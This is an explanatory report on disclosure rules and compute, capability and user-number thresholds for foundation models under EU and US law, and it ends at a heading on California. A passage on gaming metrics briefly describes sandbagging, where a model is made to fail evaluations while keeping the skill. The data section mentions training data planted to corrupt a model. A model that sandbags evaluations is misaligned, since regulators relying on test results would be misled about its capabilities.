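# Disclosure rules for compute, performance and training data in the regulation of foundation models

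## What do these disclosure rules ask for, and what is a tier?

A disclosure rule for AI is a legal duty to reveal facts about a model to the public, to a regulator or to the businesses that build products on it. The duty usually falls on the organisation that trained the model. The rules covered here apply to foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, describes them as general-purpose technologies that take large amounts of data and computation to produce. In European Union law, a foundation model is a "general-purpose AI model" and the organisation that trains it is a "provider", which most other writing calls a "developer".

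Lawmakers have mostly asked for three kinds of information: how much computation went into training, how well the model performs on tests, and what data it learned from. Developers often don't volunteer this information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) scored major developers out of 100 on their openness. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and training computation were among the most opaque areas. The 2025 average is low, though some of the drop may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

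### How a foundation model comes about

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides model development into stages, which overlap in practice and are sometimes carried out by different organisations. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its makers at the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, published nearly everything, including the data, the code and the intermediate versions as well as the finished models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The larger of the two model sizes has 32 billion parameters (also called weights), which are the numbers adjusted during training.

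Developers begin by gathering text, images or code, much of it from the internet. They then remove duplicates and harmful material and balance the rest across topics and sources. The Olmo 3 team cleaned a pool of about 9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and drew from it a training mix of about 6 trillion. Much of what a regulator or an author might want to know about training data is settled at this stage, including which sites and archives the text came from, how the developer obtained it and what the filters removed.

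The next step is pretraining, the first stage of training and usually the longest. The model predicts each next token in the data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the errors. Engineers track progress with the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5.5 trillion tokens took about nine and a half days on 512 specialised chips (GPUs) and then 35 days on 1,024.

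Those weeks account for most of the model's training time and most of its compute figure. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip. Engineers also use "compute" to mean the chips themselves.

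A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. The later stages, called post-training, shape its skills and behaviour. The developer trains it on worked examples and then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For Olmo 3, post-training took about nine days and used new data. Even a short stage can matter a great deal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra inference compute, both of which a compute count misses if it stops at the end of pretraining. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses each time it runs, for instance to work through a problem step by step before answering.

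Performance figures come from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a standard set of such tests. The Olmo team ran benchmarks throughout development, on small trial models as well as the full-sized ones, but most of the scores outsiders look at are for the finished models. The strongest version, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 78.1 out of 100 on a 2025 American school mathematics competition, compared with 0.9 for the institute's previous model of the same size.

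A developer releases a model either by letting people download its parameters or by keeping them and offering access over the internet. Often it also builds the model into a larger product. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines GPT-5 and other models with a chat window, web access and other components. A fact about the product, such as its number of users, may therefore not apply to any single model. Developers also keep updating models after release, so a test score from launch day can become outdated.

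### The five parts of a disclosure rule

Mandatory disclosure is much older than AI. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied rules on subjects from restaurant hygiene to toxic pollution and found that they share five design features: a purpose, specified disclosers, a defined scope, a set structure and channel for the information, and enforcement. For foundation models, it helps to use a slightly different list: who must disclose, what, to whom, when, and what happens if they don't.

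Who must disclose is almost always politically contested. The American disclosure rules on toxic pollution at first left out power plants and mines, which release a lot of it, and they exempted firms that handled less than a set weight of the listed chemicals a year. For foundation models, the developer is the obvious choice, but when one organisation pretrains a model and another trains it further, lawmakers have to decide which of them is responsible for the resulting model.

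What companies must disclose depends on how the rules define it. The pollution rules count pounds of each chemical released but not how poisonous it is. They also let companies choose among estimating methods, so some sudden falls in reported pollution came from a change of method rather than cleaner factories. AI disclosures already have this problem. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents of 41 model releases against 24 criteria and found that only two releases met the criterion on final training compute. Some of the others gave chip-hours or a compute budget, but without enough detail on the method or on which stage of training the figure covered. Even Olmo 3, despite its openness, missed that criterion, which its predecessor had met.

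A disclosure rule may direct information to the public, a government office or the discloser's own customers, and the choice of audience changes what the rule can achieve. The earliest American factory safety laws made employers report injury rates to the government, not to workers. No federal rule gave workers information about the dangerous chemicals they handled until 1983. A model developer might likewise send a compute figure to a regulator in confidence, give technical documents to the companies that build on its model, and publish an account of its training data. The EU requires this published account as a "training-content summary" on a template from the European Commission.

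Disclosures should be timed to changes in what they describe. Listed companies report their finances several times a year, and schools typically issue report cards annually. For a model, possible reporting times include the start of training, the release and each substantial update. If voluntary practice is any guide, one filing per developer would not be enough. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of neighbouring releases from the same model families and found that the later documentation met fewer criteria in 11 pairs and more in only six. For its first Llama model, Meta named data sources and gave their proportions, but it gave broad descriptions or categories for later ones.

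Disclosure rules can also penalize those who fail to report or who report inaccurately, but penalties have little effect if nobody checks the reports. When Fung and colleagues wrote, a company that broke the rules for reporting toxic chemicals faced a penalty of $25,000 per violation, yet the government had no systematic way to audit the numbers. American trade unions had to file financial reports under a law with significant penalties, but the Department of Labor reviewed only a small share of them for accuracy. Many unions filed late or left out information.

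### Sorting and informing

A disclosed fact can be used to sort or to inform. Sorting means using the fact to determine which legal duties apply to a model or company. Informing means that people outside the company learn something from it and act on it themselves. *International Transparency*, a later chapter of *Full Disclosure*, makes a related distinction between information that is itself the regulatory tool and information that serves as an input to government rules. Sorting is one narrow kind of such input.

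The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, contains a disclosure rule that serves almost purely to sort services. Online platforms and search engines must publish how many people use them in the EU at least once every six months. According to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* notice on user numbers, the purpose is to identify services large enough for additional obligations. The figures are public, but hardly anyone picks a different platform because of them.

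Calorie counts on menus are meant to inform diners. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes the steps that must follow. Diners must see the number, understand it and let it affect what they order, and the restaurant must then notice the change and improve what it sells. This process can fail at any step. People ignore labels, and companies improve the one figure on display while neglecting the rest. Companies sometimes act before anyone else does, as when chemical companies that had to disclose their emissions began to cut them before the press or the public had reacted. Disclosure sometimes works through intermediaries such as environmental groups, which turn raw figures into rankings. Something similar probably holds for training data, where the likely readers are publishers, researchers and journalists rather than the average chatbot user.

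Sorting and informing outsiders place different demands on the information. A number used for sorting has to be right near the dividing line, but its accuracy barely matters elsewhere. For example, a platform may be in the same class whether it has 200 million users or 300 million. The number must mean the same thing for everyone and should arrive in time for the duties it triggers, but it need not be public. Information for outsiders needs no dividing line, but its audience must be able to understand it and have some real choice to make. Of the three quantities lawmakers have considered for foundation models, compute is mostly used to sort and data disclosure mostly to inform. Performance has to be used for both, which is probably one reason it is so awkward to write into law.

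### Tiers and thresholds

A tier is a class of models or developers that carries its own set of legal duties, and a threshold is the value at which a model or developer enters a higher tier. *Drawing Lines* (Bommasani, 2023) uses American tax brackets to show why tiers are appealing and why they need upkeep. People with higher incomes pay higher rates, and officials have to keep adjusting the brackets in line with a price index. But a higher tax rate applies only to income above the line, so a dollar just above it is taxed only a few cents more than a dollar just below. A model that crosses a regulatory threshold normally takes on all the new duties at once, so its developer has a strong interest in where the threshold is set and how models are measured against it.

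Online platforms are closer to the AI case. Under the Digital Services Act, the top tier starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Services above that threshold must assess the risks they create, pay for independent audits and open data to scrutiny. A small discussion forum has none of these duties, which is what people mean when they say that tiers make rules proportionate. On 31 August 2026, the Commission placed ChatGPT in the top tier as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put its search users at 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold.

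Unlike a single rule for everyone, tiers based on user numbers require someone to decide who counts as a user, which is difficult. The 159.1 million figure covers only people who use ChatGPT's search function. WhatsApp entered the top tier in January 2026 because of one feature, Channels, which broadcasts to wide audiences, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026). PPC Land, a marketing news site, explains in its account of a dispute with the Berlin retailer Zalando that the law counts anyone who merely sees information that a platform hosts and disseminates. Zalando argued that only about 30 million people should count, which would have put it well below the threshold.

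Tiers also need updating, because a fixed threshold can become outdated. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", and they advise lawmakers to provide for changing the metric itself, not only the threshold's value. For foundation models, the metric could be a property of the developer, the resources used to build the model, its evaluation results or its effect on society. In practice, lawmakers have relied on resources, especially through compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of compute used in training.

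### How far apart are 10^25 and 10^26?

Lawmakers write compute thresholds as powers of ten because the numbers are too large for ordinary names. For example, 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to its upper tier of "systemic-risk" models, while American rules have mostly used 10^26. Each step in the exponent multiplies the quantity by ten, so the American threshold is ten times the European one.

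Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, for example, took roughly 10^24 FLOP by a standard rule of thumb. A cluster of 1,024 GPUs working at the same efficiency would need five or six weeks for a job of that size, about a year for 10^25 FLOP, and about ten years for 10^26. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price that Ettinger and colleagues assume, renting the GPUs would cost around $2 million, $20 million and $200 million respectively.

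A much larger cluster working at a steady pace might pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP on its tenth day and the American threshold of 10^26 on its hundredth. One estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

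## Why base rules on compute, performance and data?

In November 2023, while EU negotiators were arguing over the AI Act, Bommasani compared the four possible bases for a tier, from properties of the developer to effects on society. Bommasani and colleagues returned to them in the California report of 2025. They start from the principle that a threshold should match the purpose of the law. For example, a law meant to spare start-ups can exempt small firms, while a law meant to limit the spread of a dangerous skill can base its threshold on tests for that skill.

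They then ask three practical questions about any metric: when it becomes known, how well people can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. The last question comes from experience with an earlier AI law in New York, which let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. Many gave no sign of complying.

### Four bases for a tier

Facts about the developer, such as its headcount, are easy to look up and available before a model exists. They indicate how well a company can bear a legal burden, which is why American workplace-safety rules excuse firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping some injury records. But they are a poor guide to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic had few employees when their models were already among the most influential in the world, and the same was later true of DeepSeek in China. A huge company in another industry might be placed in the upper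 tier because of its size, even if it was only trying out AI. Bommasani rejected this approach outright, and the California report also advises against it.

The resources that go into a model, such as money, data, energy and compute, reflect the scale of the project, and a developer can estimate them before training starts. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a spending threshold of $100 million. Bommasani and colleagues consider compute the most attractive of these measures because costs and dataset sizes are hard to compare across developers.

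Measured capability is closer to what usually worries lawmakers. American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and laboratories test the product itself. A comparable AI rule might move a model into the upper tier if it scored above a set level at finding software vulnerabilities. But developers can't measure the score until there is a model to test, which is too late for any duty about how to train it. The tests were also immature. Bommasani, who had helped design the well-known benchmark HELM, still wrote in 2023 that evaluations weren't ready for this use. In 2025 the California report called such thresholds promising but didn't say which evaluations to trust.

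Bommasani preferred to base rules on a model's demonstrated effect on society, since that is the reason to single out some models in the first place. The Digital Services Act already does this by counting a platform's users. The effect of foundation models is harder to measure because most people use them through other products, often without knowing it. Bommasani suggested counting the applications that depend on a model or, more ambitiously, adding up the users of all those applications. Both counts treat very different uses as equal. For example, a language learner on Duolingo and an employee of the bank Morgan Stanley would each count as one user of GPT-4.

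No one kept records for either count, and when a model's parameters are free to download, even its developer can't see who is running it. Bommasani proposed using a public EU database, then under negotiation, in which companies would register AI systems for high-risk purposes. Each entry would name the foundation models the system uses, so regulators could track a model's spread much as Google Scholar tracks a paper's citations. The California report instead suggests relying on the companies that host models, which can count downloads and queries.

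The EU's AI Act gives user numbers a secondary role. When the Commission considers placing a model in the upper tier by its own decision, it may consider how many registered users the model has, and it presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users has a high impact on the European market. But a model has effects only after it has spent time on the market, so a tier based on effects applies too late for regulators to influence the model's training.

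### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) made a detailed case for basing rules on compute, after the EU and the Biden administration had done so. A later administration rescinded Biden's order, but American states have kept the idea. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute correlates with risk. More compute lowers a model's pretraining loss, lower loss usually brings more capability, and more capability brings more risk, partly because people can misuse a more capable model for worse things and partly because they rely on it in more places.

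Researchers have closely measured how loss changes with compute, and they call the patterns they found scaling laws. The relationship between loss and capability is less regular. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, and on others performance has seemed to jump. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

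Compute is a much more practical basis for rules than the alternatives. It is a single number, which a developer can calculate either from the model's design and the amount of data or from records of chip use. Large training runs are expensive enough that companies plan them carefully, so they know the approximate figure in advance and can tighten security before there is a valuable model to steal. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much computing a customer did without seeing the model's design or data. Because ten times the compute costs roughly ten times as much, a high threshold spares university laboratories and small firms.

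Compute is also difficult to game, because a developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold, without improving its methods, gets a weaker model. Benchmark scores are easier to game, since a developer can make a model fail a test while keeping the skill being tested, which is known as sandbagging.

Heim and Koessler rated eleven metrics in this way. Five of them compare as follows.

| Metric | Link to risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of gaming | Known before training | Outsiders can check it |
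|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Amount and quality of data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes | Medium to high |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

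These are first-pass judgements by two people, and the last column is open to dispute. Bommasani and colleagues come close to reversing it. They point out that outsiders can rerun a risk evaluation, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the developer's chips, and the size of the training data may be impossible to observe. Asking the cloud provider works best when a developer rents its chips, but Wan reports that all six established technology firms in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, among them Google, Meta and xAI, use their own computing clusters.

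Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, because they think a crude metric should trigger only duties that cost little or are easy to reverse. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results would determine which safeguards the model needed, and the developer could drop any precautions that proved unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it studies the ecological risk in depth.

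On this view, most AI rules wouldn't depend on compute. Small models can also infringe copyright or privacy, and discrimination in hiring depends a lot on how an employer uses a system.

### Objections to compute, and the replies

Many of the objections appear in Bommasani's essay and in Cohere's policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). Cohere develops language models, so it has a stake in how they are regulated. Its primer draws on a longer essay by Sara Hooker, who headed the company's research lab. Heim and Koessler respond directly to Hooker's essay.

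Cohere disputes that more compute reliably means more capability. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to identify cats in images, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Cleaner data, better model designs and post-training can improve a model without much extra compute. Cohere also notes that Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. This is only indirect evidence, because a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a larger one trained on little.

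Heim and Koessler reply that such improvements arrive gradually and spread across the field. A fixed threshold will go out of date and should be updated, they argue, but a model trained with far more compute than its contemporaries should still tend to be more capable. This reply is weaker for post-training, which by their own figures can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The upper end of that range is twice the tenfold gap between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. They suggest a safety margin of about a factor of ten. They also expected pretraining to remain decisive for the foreseeable future, an assumption that has looked less secure as developers have shifted effort to post-training and inference.

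A second objection is that compute predicts capability but not harm. Bommasani observed that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, and that nobody had shown that compute predicts the results of risk evaluations, let alone effects on society. Cohere compares a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, when the same wattage could power a refrigerator or flow through a dangling live wire. A model that searches a historical archive may be harmless, while a similar model that summarises hospital notes could injure someone. Toxic training data can also make even a small model harmful, and safety training can reduce the harm a large model does.

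Heim and Koessler concede nearly all of this. They reply that regulators need an early and inexpensive way to decide where to look, and that other laws should deal with the hospital. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, later testing can clear it. But a dangerous model below the threshold would not be sent for that testing, so the mistake would go uncorrected. Their defence therefore depends heavily on how good the other laws are.

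Text and image models raise the same problem, because language models have used much more compute than other kinds. Bommasani argued that a threshold high enough to pick out the leading language models would probably miss every image generator, while one low enough to include Stable Diffusion, an image model implicated in AI-generated pornography, would take in many language models. Cohere adds that multilingual models need extra compute for each language, so a single threshold could burden them for reasons unrelated to risk.

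Regulators could set separate compute thresholds for specialised models, as the Biden order did with 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler are unsure about this approach and think it makes sense only if scaling laws hold in the field concerned and few enough developers would cross the threshold. Specialised biology tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, which puts them within reach of many laboratories. Other rules should cover harms such as pornographic images, because compute thresholds target large-scale dangers from general-purpose models.

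Finally, compute doesn't reflect how widely a model is distributed. Bommasani gives the example of Gopher, a large model that Google never released and that could hardly affect the public as GPT-4 did. The defenders answer that user numbers don't exist before release, and that some dangers don't depend on users, such as the theft of an unreleased model. Heim and Koessler are open to adding a user count later to cover the most widely used models.

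By this point the two sides are close. Bommasani opposed using compute as the only basis for a tier but accepted it alongside other criteria. The California report, written after this exchange, concludes that compute thresholds "may function best when used as an initial filter", which is also Heim and Koessler's position.

### Who wants performance figures, and for what?

If regulators use compute as a first filter, they need a better measure for the second, and performance is the obvious candidate. To decide whether a model needs special safeguards, an agency has to know what the model can do, especially in areas such as hacking. Governments also buy AI systems and want to know how well they work.

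Businesses that build on a model have more immediate reasons to want disclosure. A company that puts a model into its own product takes on some of the risk that the model will fail. Information about the model's weaknesses and existing safeguards helps the company decide what protections to add. Investors and journalists use performance scores to judge which developer is ahead.

Developers already publish much of this information, at least where it makes their models look good. Wan found that 12 of 13 companies, all but the image company Midjourney, published capability evaluations for their flagship models. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. This is probably because high mathematics scores attract customers, while documented dangers could be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

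Even the published scores are hard to rely on. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model trained on the questions can score well without having the skill being tested. The argument for a legal duty to disclose therefore applies mostly to risk results and testing methods.

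Bommasani and colleagues would also have developers disclose the conditions under which outside testers worked. Readers may take an external evaluation as an assurance of safety, so they should know how much time and access the testers had, whether the developer paid them and whether it limited what they could publish.

### Who wants to know about training data?

Data disclosure has a more varied audience. Authors and publishers want to know whether a developer used their work and had permission. Competition authorities might ask whether one company has exclusive rights to an important source. Child-protection groups have reason to worry about abuse images in the data, and security specialists about material planted to corrupt the model. The California report cites all four concerns (copyright, competition, safety and security) as reasons for openness about how developers acquire data.

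The people who help produce the data have interests too. Chatbot users may want to know whether their conversations are used for training and whether they can withdraw them. Wan found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, among others, didn't explain whether or how a deletion request would remove a user's data from the training data. Other indicators in the index cover the workers developers hire to write or label examples, including their pay and location.

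Researchers need data disclosure to interpret performance figures, because they can't check whether a model was trained on any of the test questions without knowing what was in its training set.

Little of this depends on a model's tier. A small model can contain as much pirated text, relative to its size, as a large one, and Cohere points out that harmful data can produce harmful output at low levels of compute. That favours a duty on every developer, whatever the model's tier. Data would also make a poor threshold, because quality matters as much as quantity and there is no standard way to measure quality.

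A confidential report to a regulator would reach few of the interested parties because they are so scattered. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often prioritize public disclosure, since citizens, journalists, academics and campaign groups are often the first to notice harm from a technology and governments have limited staff to look for it.

Developers have an equally clear reason to resist disclosing their data sources, which is the information authors most want. A list of sources can help a rights holder sue, and Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion.

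### How much do developers reveal unprompted?

The best evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. Rishi Bommasani helps lead the index, wrote *Drawing Lines* and was a lead writer of the California report, so these three sources aren't independent of one another.

The latest edition, from December 2025, has 100 one-point items, of which 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its distribution and use. One item is whether the company discloses the compute used in the final training run.

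Wan's team contacted 23 companies and scored 13 on their flagship models. Seven companies filled in their own reports, and the team compiled the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every item separately and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies could then contest the results or add information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

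Scores varied widely around the low average. IBM scored 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

Companies earned on average 15 per cent of the points for disclosing basic properties of their training data, such as size and languages, and 31 per cent for disclosing how they acquired the data. For compute, they earned 26 per cent. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for their final training run, and the models that probably used the most compute were among those with the least information. Average scores were higher for capabilities, at 40 per cent, and risks, at 32 per cent.

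The fall in the average since 2024 is hard to interpret because the method has changed with each edition. The 2023 average was only 37, and much of the rise in 2024 came from companies submitting new information for the first time. For 2025 the team kept only nine items unchanged, added 55 and made some of the others stricter.

There are better signs that some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but left it out in 2025, even though its total score was still among the highest. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74 per cent to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere were among those that declined. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

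### Would the market produce disclosure without a law?

Some commenters on the draft California report thought AI companies were already doing a good deal voluntarily. They pointed to published safety reports, documentation standards and downloadable models, and considered the industry more cooperative than tobacco or fossil-fuel companies had been. They argued that if customers value openness, developers will compete to provide it.

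The 2025 index is a reasonable test of the market argument, because its team judged that the EU's new rules had little effect on the scores so far. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged more than twice the score of companies that serve both businesses and consumers, which supports the argument. Wan suggests that business customers have more use for the information and more to lose without it. IBM advertises its Granite models by contrasting them with rivals trained on pirated data.

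The comparison is less reliable than it looks, though. It involves only four companies, and one of them, Amazon, scored just 39. All four wrote their own reports, whereas the index team had to compile the reports for five of the seven mixed companies. Companies that wrote their own tended to score higher, so part of the gap may come from the effort they put into the questionnaire.

Five of the largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all ranked in the middle. Wan interprets this to mean that they want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. Their customers keep buying without knowing the training compute or the data sources, and compute may be a competitive secret worth protecting. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. But IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million,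 and a developer that has invested far more in its methods may have more to lose by describing them.

Voluntary disclosure has improved in some areas. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 developers. It found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, with a few companies well ahead of the rest. It was still unclear how common serious incidents and other harms were. Developers reported child sexual abuse material, but the extent of most other misuse remained unknown. Partnership on AI also warns that developers increasingly disclose information privately, under both voluntary commitments and recent laws.

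Market pressure leads developers to disclose mainly facts that help sell a model or that business customers insist on seeing. It has produced much less information for authors, who aren't customers, or for regulators who need the compute figures of the largest models. A legal duty would give those groups information that competition has so far failed to supply.

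## Which tiers have lawmakers drawn?

The first compute threshold in American policy came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required the Department of Commerce to collect reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequences. Companies had to describe their training plans, their protection of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests to the government, but not to the public. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists its threshold as revoked. California and New York both adopted the 10^26 threshold in their own laws.

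### The EU's lower tier

The EU AI Act has two tiers for foundation models, and the lower one covers every general-purpose AI model. The Act defines these models by how general they are and sets no numerical threshold, so a company with a mid-sized model could have trouble telling whether its model qualifies. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

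The Commission chose 10^23 because it is roughly the compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, and the Act's preamble treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality. An earlier draft used a lower figure, but the Commission dropped it after deciding that the smallest models among its examples, which academic groups and non-profits had built for research, weren't typical of what the Act should cover.

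The figure is only indicative. A system that does only one thing, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or modeling the weather, falls outside the tier even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. An unusually versatile model could qualify with less compute than the figure. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

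*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the duties of providers in the lower tier. They must keep technical documentation ready for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also give a second set of documents to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish the training-content summary.

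Only the first set of documents has to include the training compute. Business customers are entitled to the number of parameters and to the type and origin of the training data, but the public isn't entitled to the parameter count. Even the AI Office has to ask for the documentation of a lower-tier model.

The Act applies to providers anywhere in the world once they put a model on the EU market. Offering the model for download, through an app or through a programming interface counts. Internal use can also count if the provider depends on the model to deliver a service to others or if using the model affects people's rights in the EU. A provider based outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative in the EU before putting a model on the market.

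### What puts a model in the EU's upper tier?

A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to establish directly, Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can amend this threshold and add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the main Act authorises.

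A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The European Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before pretraining begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks start at that point, possibly months before the model is finished. The provider reports its figure to two significant digits and explains the calculation. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking its compute use throughout the model's life.

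The provider can argue in the same notification that its model doesn't belong in the tier, for instance because benchmark results or forecasts put it well behind the leading models. As the leading models improve, this argument becomes easier to make for a model of fixed ability, even though its compute figure stays the same. The provider bears the burden of proof and has to meet the upper tier's duties while the Commission decides. It can't use its safeguards as grounds for leaving the tier, because the Commission reasons that a controlled risk still has to be managed.

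A model can also enter the tier from below the compute threshold. The Commission may designate one on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act tells it to consider seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the dataset
- the training compute, or substitutes such as cost, training time and energy use
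- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The list uses three of the four bases for a tier that Bommasani compared (resources, capability and effect on society) and leaves out the size of the developer. Only the business-user criterion includes a number. The annex doesn't rank the criteria or say how many a model must meet, so the Commission has considerable discretion and a developer below 10^25 FLOP can't be certain of staying in the lower tier. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a model's designation after six months, but it must give new reasons.

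Providers in the upper tier must test their models, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model against theft. Their technical documentation must cover evaluation methods and results. The Act itself makes hardly any of this public. However, the Commission must publish a list of the models in the tier, so outsiders should be able to learn whether a model is in it without learning how much compute went into the model.

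### How the EU treats open and modified models

The Act relaxes some duties for models under a free and open-source licence. Their providers don't have to prepare the documentation for authorities or for business customers, and those based outside the EU don't need a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a training-content summary because, the European Commission explains, an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data or how the developer respected copyright.

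Many models that people loosely call open won't qualify for the exemption. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. It can't ban commercial use or, as Meta's Llama licences do, require a special licence above a certain number of users. Offering the model only on a website that charges for access or shows paid advertisements counts as making money from it, but selling optional support doesn't. The provider must also publish the parameters and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption suits models such as Olmo 3.

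The exemption for open models doesn't cover the upper tier. Anyone can copy and alter a downloadable model, and its developer can't recall it, so it makes sense that openness alone doesn't excuse a provider from assessing systemic risks.

The Commission treats a company that further trains someone else's model as the provider of the new version if the extra training uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original was in the upper tier, the new version is too. In the lower tier, the company's documentation and data summary need to cover only what it changed. The Commission chose a ratio because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed compute threshold would have been stricter for those who modify large models. It acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were big enough to meet the test.

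When a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, a third of the relevant threshold applies instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the upper tier and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for one in the lower tier.

### Did the EU's 2026 amendments move the threshold?

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of 8 July 2026, left the EU AI Act's compute and business-user thresholds unchanged. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, Article 51 still sets the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and Annex XIII still has its presumption at 10,000 business users. Ansari also listed the 10^25 threshold as in force in September 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the changes the regulation did make, including later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibited practices and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office.

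France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission preferred to keep the matter apart from its wider effort to simplify digital law, and it could act without the Omnibus by adopting a delegated act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) relays a report of an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months.

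The duties for both tiers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission had not yet requested the formal technical standards that model providers could follow to be presumed compliant.

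### California combines compute with revenue

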